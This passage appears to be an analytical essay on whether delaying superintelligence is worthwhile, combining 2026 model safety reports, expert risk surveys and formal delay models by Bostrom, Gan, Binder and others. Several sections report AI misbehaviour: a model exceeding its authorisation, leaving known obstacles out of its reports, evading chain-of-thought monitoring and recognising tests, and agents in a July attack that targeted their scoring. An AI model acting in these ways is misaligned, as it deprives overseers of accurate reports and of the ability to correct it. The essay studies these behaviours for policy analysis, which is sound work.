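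In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier had given OpenAI a strong reason to fix this problem, but it still had not reliably done so. The safety testing did work, however, since the company found the fault and held the model back.

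OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews the model's system card, the document in which a company describes a model's risks and test results. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

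OpenAI also found that its safety checks had become less informative. One check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem, which may reveal a plan to cheat. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring. thezvi accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions, but he doubts that this will last.

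GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret. If a model recognised 90 tests out of 100, only the other ten would show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Recognising tests does not mean that a model is hiding anything, and OpenAI's results do not show that this one is, but they make it harder to rule out.

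### Signs that alignment is keeping up

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, the model it released in September, as "low". An outside opinion is worth more because Anthropic was judging its own product. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a related claim about the models Anthropic had on 15 July and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

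Low risk does not prove good alignment, though, because a model with bad aims would pose little risk of catastrophe if it were too weak to carry them out. That protection disappears as models improve. METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review is therefore reassuring about those models but less so about later ones.

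More direct evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in August, in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Optimists hope for this because if AI can do alignment research, faster AI progress would bring better safety methods as well as greater danger. OpenAI shares this hope, and wrote in a September post that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and alignment.

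But nobody can fix a failure until someone finds it, and the most worrying failures are those that a model hides or that appear only in much more powerful systems. Finding them takes judgement about what to look for. METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI models designed, and designing tests is a large part of this work. AI might therefore become very good at fixing known failures while people still have to find new ones. Capabilities research has more goals that a computer can check, so automation may speed it up more, and alignment could fall further behind even as alignment research gets faster.

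More people working on safety could make up some of the difference. OpenAI says that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up after the July attack. This shows that a company can move people quickly when it wants to, but OpenAI did not report the starting level, so we can't tell from the growth how much of its research goes into safety.

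The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers dealt with safety. That figure is old, and papers are a poor measure of effort inside companies that keep much of their work secret. Nobody knows what share would be enough, because it depends on how hard alignment is, and it could be less than 2% or more than half.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

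In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. It was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI.

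The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The higher estimate for the second suggests that the wording affected people's answers, perhaps because naming a cause made the danger easier to picture. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Concern was therefore common, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

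The Forecasting Research Institute got lower numbers from a 2022 tournament in which participants debated their forecasts over several months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. These questions were narrower than Grace's because they covered only extinction by 2100. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

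All of these people answered before the 2026 incidents and before AI could do much of a researcher's work, so a new survey might give quite different results. Answers about total risk are not direct estimates of *k*, the catastrophe probability added by each year of acceleration, but they do limit how long a delay could be worthwhile. At the earlier break-even of 0.6 percentage points a year, someone who counts only people now alive and puts the total risk at 5% should reject any delay longer than about eight years, even if it removed the risk completely. For the median superforecaster, the limit would be under eight months.

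### The case that alignment is easy enough

Barnett thinks today's models are strong evidence that alignment is going well. In January he wrote that current models appear "genuinely ethical and thoughtful" in the vast majority of conversations. Some people worry that a model might only pretend to share its developers' aims until it is powerful enough to stop. Barnett sees no evidence for this beyond the logical possibility, and he does not think governments should base policy on a possibility alone.

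He is right that ordinary use is some evidence. People who worried about AI in the past often pictured a machine that took instructions absurdly literally, but language models usually understand what people mean. The events of July also fit part of his view. The agents were not patiently hiding their aims, and investigators could work out afterwards what they had done, so engineers can learn from failures of that kind.

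But the attack is still evidence against his view, and conversations may be the wrong place to look for misbehaviour. A chatbot answering questions has few chances to do anything drastic, whereas an agent working for hours on a difficult goal will meet obstacles that it could overcome by breaking a rule. And if models increasingly recognise tests, test results become weaker evidence that their good behaviour is real.

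### The case that alignment is very hard

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what goals the system has. Engineers can't infer the goals from good behaviour in training either, because many different sets of goals would produce the same behaviour.

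They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting things that used to go along with that, such as sex and sweet food, rather than wanting to pass on as many genes as possible. Once they had the technology, people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that goes along with helpfulness only under present conditions. A superintelligence would have far more power to change those conditions.

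Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers will not be able to learn by trial and error when it matters most. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on one strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

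The July attack fits the evolutionary comparison quite well, since training had rewarded high scores and the agents targeted the scoring. It fits the last step less well, because people keep finding such faults in weaker systems, and each is a chance to improve the methods before the dangerous system exists. How much this helps depends on how abruptly AI goes from too weak to take over to strong enough. Engineers will see many intermediate failures if the change takes ten years, but they may see very few if AI research speeds up as thezvi expects.

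Barnett's view implies a short lag or none, so speeding up AI would add little risk. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very long lag, so they think a few extra months would not help much and want a ban lasting many years. The case for a modest slowdown is strongest if the truth lies between these positions, with alignment unsolved but researchers making real progress. The evidence from 2026 fits that middle position best, because companies are finding serious faults and fixing some of them. But all of that evidence comes from systems that could not have taken over.

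### What if alignment succeeds?

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks solving alignment would not remove the danger, contrary to what the arguments above assume. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that superintelligence is dangerous mainly because of the power it gives, whether a person or an uncontrolled machine uses that power.

Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for help with a biological weapon. An aligned system should refuse, if "aligned" includes refusing such requests. But the methods developers use to make a model refuse also help others make one that doesn't, and some armies and open-source groups will want systems without such limits. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with dangerous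 biology.

Someone could plausibly make such a request. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and it tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people. Nielsen thinks a lack of competence usually holds such groups back, and superintelligence could supply that competence.

Nielsen does not think developers can keep the useful knowledge and leave out the harmful part. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A system that understands biology well enough to cure most diseases will also understand how to cause them. Barnett makes a similar point, that the useful AI and the dangerous AI are the same, but Nielsen draws the opposite conclusion.

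Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt. Governments can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use superintelligence for defence as well. People have dealt with thousands of new technologies this way, and he expects it to work in the short term. He doubts that it will keep working if capabilities jump, or if some weapons turn out to be much easier to make than to defend against. In one mildly encouraging example he gives, scientists working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from reversed molecules that might escape every immune system, recognised the danger and publicly gave up the work. But they were a small group of experts, and superintelligence could let many more people do the same work.

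If Nielsen is right, alignment research may even make things worse. Companies can sell a well-behaved AI more easily than an erratic one, so alignment work makes superintelligence more profitable and brings it closer. He accepts that it reduces some risks, but objects that companies already have a commercial reason to pay for this kind of safety, while hardly anyone pays to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. His objection is weaker if uncontrolled AI is the larger danger, because without alignment work a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe before any cult could use it.

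The danger he describes also differs in kind from the one that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Launching a misaligned superintelligence is mostly a step risk. A world where many people have access to dangerous power has a state risk, which continues for as long as they have it. Suppose 1,000 groups had such power and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe would be about 1% a year, or 9.6% over ten years, even if every alignment problem had been solved.

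A delay that researchers spent entirely on alignment would postpone this danger without reducing it. If governments used the time to build defences that halved the yearly hazard, the ten-year risk would fall to about 4.9%. Some of those defences, such as vaccines, are medical, so on Nielsen's view some of the progress that cures disease also makes it safer to have superintelligence.

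## How much safety a delay would buy

Counting only people now alive, and without direct medical benefits, delaying superintelligence by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Whether a delay would lower it that much depends on the kind of danger AI poses and how people use the year.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to get from one generation of AI to the next. Keeping the old system in use carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each month (a state risk), and launching the new system carries a 3% chance (a step risk). Over the year these add up to about 5.4%. If the company takes 24 months instead, the state risk doubles from 2.4% to 4.8% and the step risk is still 3%, so the delay raises the total to 7.8%.

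The extra time helps only if it produces safety knowledge. If research in the first year halved both risks from then on, the company would face a risk of 2.4% in that year, 1.2% in the second and 1.5% at the launch, or 5.1% in all. In this example, halving the risks barely makes up for the longer exposure.

### When waiting stops paying

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of this choice, which Bostrom summarises. In the model, humanity faces a background hazard from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a successful superintelligence would end. Launching superintelligence carries a one-off risk, which safety research reduces over time. Waiting is worthwhile until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard rate.

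If the background hazard is *b* per year and the launch risk at time *t* is *p*, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*). Waiting longer lowers the first factor and raises the second. If *p* falls at a constant rate *g*, the two effects balance when

*p = b / (b + g)*

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch once the risk is down to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, that would take about 30 years.

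Someone who cares only about people now alive would launch sooner, because their background hazard includes dying of disease. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, this person should launch when the risk falls to about 7%, after about ten and a half years. Another year's delay would then remove 0.7 percentage points of risk, which is also the break-even reduction when superintelligence has a 93% chance of success (0.93 × 0.75%). Binder's condition is therefore equivalent to the earlier inequality.

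### A plan that puts safety first

Binder's condition takes the rate of safety progress as given. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) makes that rate depend on how a company divides its computing power. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Total compute doubles every six months, and stronger AI also speeds up capability research.

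Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against every later system:

*monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. Both kinds of hazard rise steeply with capability, so at full speed three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A company can't make up for lost time just by putting more compute into safety, because returns diminish. Moving all its compute into safety research multiplies safety's share of compute by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.7.

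The regulator promises to keep the combined hazard for three leading companies under a ceiling of 4.9% a month. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. This deadline allows 30 months of development in all.

Keeping both promises is hard. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research, so this would take at least 17 months, plus any time spent building the system. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

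Gan proposes that the company put all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. After that year its total compute has quadrupled, so 12.5% of it does as much capability research as 50% did at the start. The company follows its original capability path a year late and puts the other 87.5% into safety.

This plan costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services. In the central case, it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%. If safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in that case, the lowest level at which the plan stays within the ceiling, the probability under the plan is 8%.

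The five-year average obscures a large loss to medicine. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so biologists who relied on the company's models would lose them for that time. A milder version is possible if the regulator can be confident that productivity is at its central value. The company then does only safety research for 7.5 months and afterwards gives customers 39% of its compute. This reduces five-year service value by 4.1% and leaves an 8% risk.

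A company can also improve safety without any delay by moving compute from customers to safety research, without taking any from capability research. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the risk by 29 points, compared with 55 points for a year-long pause that moves capability researchers' compute into safety. If that is roughly right, patients could give up some help from today's models without waiting any longer for superintelligence.

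### How much depends on guesswork

The 75%, the 18 months and the year a rival would need are judgements by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, not measurements. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research either. Gan derived it from the group's judgement that a cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and worked backwards to estimate that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

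Other people can put their own estimates into the same formula. The table shows how many percentage points of risk the 12-month pause would remove at different levels of total risk, if the pause cut the hazard in the same proportion. The last column assumes that safety research is a tenth as productive.

| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Points removed, central productivity | Points removed, a tenth of that |
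|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 15 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.38% | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Suppose a person puts the total risk at 5%, the median in the large survey of AI researchers. If the AI Futures Project is right about the productivity of safety research, the pause would cut that risk by 3.1 points, about five times the break-even, so this person should want it. At a tenth of that productivity, the same person should reject it. The median superforecaster, who puts the risk at 0.38%, should reject it at either level of productivity when counting only people now alive. Much of the dispute about delay is therefore about how much a year of safety research achieves, which gets far less attention than the total risk.

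Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a proposal to guarantee minimum shares of compute to customers and safety research, leaving less for capabilities, would raise the 75% risk by about 5 points. Making the company do its research with older models would raise it by 17 points, because the company would spend longer in the most dangerous stage.

Even a strict ceiling on monthly risk can raise the total risk, because a low monthly risk adds up over years. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the central case and the full-speed risk is still 75%, the ceiling delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 percentage points. A company that stayed just under the ceiling for 30 months, at 4.9% a month, would run a 77% risk in total.

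### When to pause

In Gan's central case, early pauses reduce risk the most, because the first system is fairly safe to keep running and what researchers learn from it makes all later systems safer. A 12-month pause at the start, with capability researchers' compute going to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. After about month 17, pausing adds risk, because the company is keeping a very dangerous system and little development remains for the research to make safer.

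Bostrom favours a later pause, because researchers would learn more from a system that is already capable of AGI. Gan tests a version of this idea in which, as AI improves, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best time to start the pause then moves to month 9.2. But pausing at that point leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once, so an early pause is only slightly worse even under these assumptions. In this model, an early pause starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, so the result doesn't show whether to pause before then.

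### How a delay could raise the risk

A delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might end. According to Gan, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the same distinction between state and step risk in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). According to Bostrom, a 2020 version by Aschenbrenner argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people can already make weapons that might end civilisation but are still too poor to spend much on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve long-run survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

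The usual reply is that the other dangers are small compared with the AI risk that a year of safety research would remove. This reply is much weaker if safety research is unproductive or existing AI makes the other dangers worse. Bostrom thinks near-AGI systems could help people make bioweapons or set off a major war. Governments can reduce some of these dangers without superintelligence, such as by screening orders for genetic material.

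Another worry is that unused compute, the hardware overhang mentioned earlier, could make AI advance very abruptly once a pause ends. In Gan's model, this abrupt progress can lower the risk. Even if safety research is useless, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the company then spends less time at each dangerous level. But this result assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast the company takes it. If haste makes a step more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider possible, the faster progress could add risk.

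A better answer is to keep a limit in place after the pause. In Gan's plan, the company resumes at its original pace and uses the spare compute for safety. This works only if somebody can enforce the limit when the company could go several times faster.

Work could also move to less careful developers. Suppose a careful leader would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival a 40% risk, and the rival has a 10% chance of getting there first. The overall risk is 13%. A year's pause lowers the leader's risk to 5% but gives the rival time to catch up. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 25%, the overall risk rises to 13.75%. In this example, the pause reduces the overall risk only if the rival's chance stays below about 23%.

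The leader can respond by pausing only for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. If the United States and China were about equally advanced, he suggests, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. One side might still cheat, or accuse the other of cheating.

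Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but in racing models, such as *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, the rival acts strategically. A rival that was hurrying only because it feared losing might respond to a pause by slowing down too. If its chance of winning then stayed at 10%, the pause in the example would lower the overall risk to 8.5%. A rival that saw an opportunity might speed up instead.

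Bostrom also fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban, because a launch, like getting into cold water, can always be put off a little longer. He adds that those in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. A permanent ban would be the worst outcome for patients. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of lasting another 50 years, the expected delay would be 3.5 years, and the pause would have to reduce risk by about 2.1 percentage points to break even, ignoring any safety gained in the extra years. An expiry date would help, but the pause might then end before the safety work was ready.

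Bostrom lists several other ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

| What could go wrong | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause later | Start it when AI reaches a set level of capability, not on a set date |
| Governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility | State the risk as a probability; a 10% danger usually doesn't materialise |
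| Bad rules produce paperwork instead of safety | Regulate things that inspectors can check, such as the use of compute |
| An exemption for national security moves the work into secret military projects | Include military projects, which probably requires an international agreement |
| Calls for a pause convince governments that AI is a strategic prize | Leading governments already treat it as one |
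| The economy suffers and people become more hostile to each other | Let companies go on selling the models they already have |
| Enforcing the pause creates a powerful system of control that outlives it | Inspect only the few sites big enough to train frontier models |
| Some campaigners turn to violence and the issue becomes polarised | Leaders of the campaign can condemn violence, but may not prevent it |
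| AI companies join forces to play down the danger | Some company heads now call for a slower pace themselves |

Some of these replies are weak. For example, inspectors can count chips, but they may not be able to tell whether researchers are using them for safety or capabilities. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and some, such as military secrecy, could happen without a pause. He also says that even a failed campaign might still help by leading governments to fund more safety research as a compromise.

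### Learning from use

Barnett's objection, that technologies become safe mainly through use, is more basic. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes two ways to learn about a technology's effects, expanding its use and waiting. Expansion reveals effects, but in the model it is irreversible. Waiting delays the benefits but also brings information, since some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology.

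Barnett's claim doesn't hold when the first failure is irreversible. Suppose every release of a very powerful system has a 5% chance of going badly wrong. If people can recover, developers see a failure about once in 20 releases and can make later ones safer. If the first failure kills everyone, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving ten releases. The survivors will have seen only successes, but ten successes in a row are more likely than not even at this level of danger.

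Barnett could reply that developers will learn from smaller failures in weaker systems, as they did from July's attack by OpenAI's agents. How much this helps depends on how many of the lessons still apply to stronger systems. If they all do, Gan's safety-first plan works even when research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the central case. If half the knowledge does not carry over, research has to be about 1.07 times as productive, so the plan fails in the central case.

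A pause in building more capable models doesn't stop people from learning from the ones already in use. Gan assumes that about half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like studying deployed models. A 12-month pause in which all compute went to customers would lower the risk from 75% to about 63%. A pause that also moved the capability researchers' compute into safety would lower it to about 20%. Barnett is right that developers learn a great deal from use, but they can get much of that benefit without building a more dangerous system.

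Koh and Sanguanmoo also study how to regulate a company that knows more about its technology than the regulator does, and that bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the company may expand the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself. The company has to wait if it wants to go faster. If it chooses to go slower, it probably has bad news about the technology, which should also concern society because society is less willing to take risks than the company is.

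When the set of possible technology levels is limited, this is also the only rule that offers that guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. A cap that rises with good evidence is less likely than a fixed ban to become the permanent prohibition that Bostrom fears. But the proof doesn't establish the right speed, and it covers only one company with no rivals.

### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

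Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety research could be harmful, not just useless. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

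The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work makes the first failure happen later, when AI is more powerful.

If all three are true, safety work makes the expected outcome worse. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and are disturbed that the argument is so hard to refute.

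An optimist can argue that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI's power to protect people kept up with its power to harm them, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief period when harm outweighed protection would be enough for disaster.

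Safety can be imperfect at every moment without making failure certain. Suppose the annual risk of failure is 1% for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The annual risks add up to 20% over all future time, which means an 18% chance that a failure ever happens. Failure becomes certain only if the risk stops falling fast enough. Human error might well keep it from doing so, but at a constant 0.1% a year the average wait for a failure would be 1,000 years, and many people would live good lives in the meantime.

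The second premise also has a limit, because once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, a later failure can't kill a larger share of humanity. Postponing that failure also gives people more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would no longer apply once AI could do the maximum possible damage, but they doubt there is a maximum, because an AI might do things worse than killing everyone. They also accept that some measures make a fall both less likely and less harmful, like handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab on the way down.

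Their argument applies best to safety work that only hides small failures. The July attack alarmed OpenAI enough that it moved more of its researchers' time to safety. If a superficial fix had stopped those agents' visible misbehavior, the same fault might have become visible only in a stronger system.

Binder's condition suggests a related danger. A company that cares only about people now alive might launch once the risk falls to 7%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 1%. If a new safety method cuts the risk from 8% to 5%, the company will launch at once, and the world loses the years in which governments might have made the company wait.

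None of this counts against delay itself, because a halt doesn't take the climber higher as chalk does. Gan also compares AI development to a climb, and the pause to a stay at base camp to get used to the altitude. In his main scenario the danger ends at the summit, whereas the climber with the chalk goes on until she falls. But even when Gan assumes that the danger continues past the summit and fades as safety knowledge grows, a year's pause devoted to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 55 percentage points.

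## What people alive today stand to gain or lose

People who die during a delay don't benefit from the safety it adds. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out when launching AI would be best for people alive now. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, and leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, for later work. His paper is the strongest person-affecting reply to the argument for net harm, because he grants that AI might kill everyone and still finds that launching within a few years is often best.

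### Launching now or never

The simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, going by a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

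*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. At a 96% risk, everyone dies in 24 cases out of 25, but average life expectancy is still 56 years because the survivors in the remaining case live so long. Few people would take that gamble. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower. Bostrom told readers who took the figure as a recommendation that it only identifies when life expectancy rises under the model's assumptions, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

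The limit also depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would fall to 33%. It would be 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

A second model allows a delay, during which safety research lowers the risk of the launch but people go on dying. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

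*t\* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

- *t\** is the best delay, in years.
- *p₀* is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If it falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).
- *m₀* is the yearly hazard of death before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m₁* is the yearly hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

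If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of about 0.7 years, or eight months. In this model, people now alive do best if humanity launches after that delay, when the chance that everyone dies is still 18.6%.

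The exact date has little effect on average life expectancy. Waiting the eight months raises it by less than one year out of 1,120. Waiting five years instead would lower it by about 2%, to 1,094 years, and would cut the risk to 11.8%.

A long delay is best only if safety improves at a moderate pace. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching the AI at once is best because waiting reduces the risk too little. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because the risk soon becomes small.

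Some readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and suggested a million or a billion, but that would hardly change the timing. Even if nobody died after a successful launch, the eight-month delay would shrink only to five months. With a much smaller medical benefit, such as superintelligence raising average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would give a delay of nearly 11 years.

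### Checking the death rate

The constant mortality rate of 2.5% a year is about three times the current world death rate of 0.75%. At 2.5%, 22% of people alive today would die within ten years, though most are fairly young and will die decades from now. The assumption therefore overstates the harm of waiting.

Bostrom does not test how much this matters. With 0.75% instead of 2.5%, his formula gives a delay of about 11 years rather than eight months, and the launch happens when the risk is 6%.

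Neither figure is exact, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they age. If their death rate stayed at 0.75% a year, they would live another 133 years on average, which is far too long. A death rate that starts at 0.75% and rises by about 3.8% a year fits both today's deaths and the average of 40 remaining years. With that rising rate, the best delay is about 8.4 years. In the table, the risk falls by 10% a year, and only the second column comes from Bostrom.

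| Risk if launched today | Best delay, constant 2.5% mortality | Constant 0.75% | Rising from 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24.6 years | 18.3 years |

The check also explains why this model seems to support a much earlier launch than the break-even inequality does. Near the best launch date, another year's delay must reduce risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at the death rate Bostrom assumes, but only by about 0.6 points at the current death rate. The 0.6-point figure is almost the same as the earlier break-even figure without direct medical benefits.

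### Impatience, better lives and caution

Three further changes bring the model closer to how people might value their own futures.

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year now. The average of 1,400 more years that superintelligence offers is then worth about 33 years, which is less than twice the value of what people already have, since their average of 40 more years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore lengthens the best delay and lowers the limit in the launch-or-never model from 97% to about 44%.

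Life after a successful launch might also be better, with less illness and more wealth. When Bostrom counts each later year as twice as good, the limit rises to about 72% and delays become shorter. An impatient person might want to launch sooner, because waiting postpones the better life as well as the longer one. But if risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch at once only if the risk is below about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. Above that level, waiting improves their chances of reaching the better life.

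The last change adds risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends. Bostrom represents this with a formula from health economics in which a life twice as long is only about 1.67 times as good. Someone with these preferences would need at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. This lowers the launch-or-never limit again, to about 61%. He notes that a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones is also highly sensitive to how quickly extra benefits lose their value.

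The table adds these changes one after another, with risk falling by 10% a year and mortality at 2.5%.

| What people value | Best delay, risk starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
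| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With all three changes, the launch still goes ahead at a risk of 18 to 21%. If safety research halved the risk every year, that figure would fall to about 4%, so the pace of safety work affects the risk of the best launch far more than risk aversion does.

The death rate matters less once the model includes discounting and better lives, but it still has an effect. At a starting risk of 20%, a death rate of 0.75% changes the third row's result from an immediate launch to a delay of about 2.4 years.

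### A pause after the system is ready

So far the models assume that superintelligence is available today and that safety improves at a steady pace. A more detailed version separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. The pause begins with the "safety windfall" mentioned earlier, when researchers can first work on the real system. The table below shows the progress Bostrom assumes during the pause in a typical scenario. The last column is calculated from his rates.

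| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Fall over the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work on the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Depends on length |

Suppose AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and safety research lowers that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The risk is then 15.5% when the system is ready. The first 3.6 months of a pause reduce the risk more than those five years of slower progress do. The best pause lasts about nine months and lowers the risk to about 9.4%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover both fast stages of safety progress.

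Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip the five years, get AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes about four and a half years sooner than under the previous plan, and its risk is only about one percentage point higher. This is the basis for his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 80%, however, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

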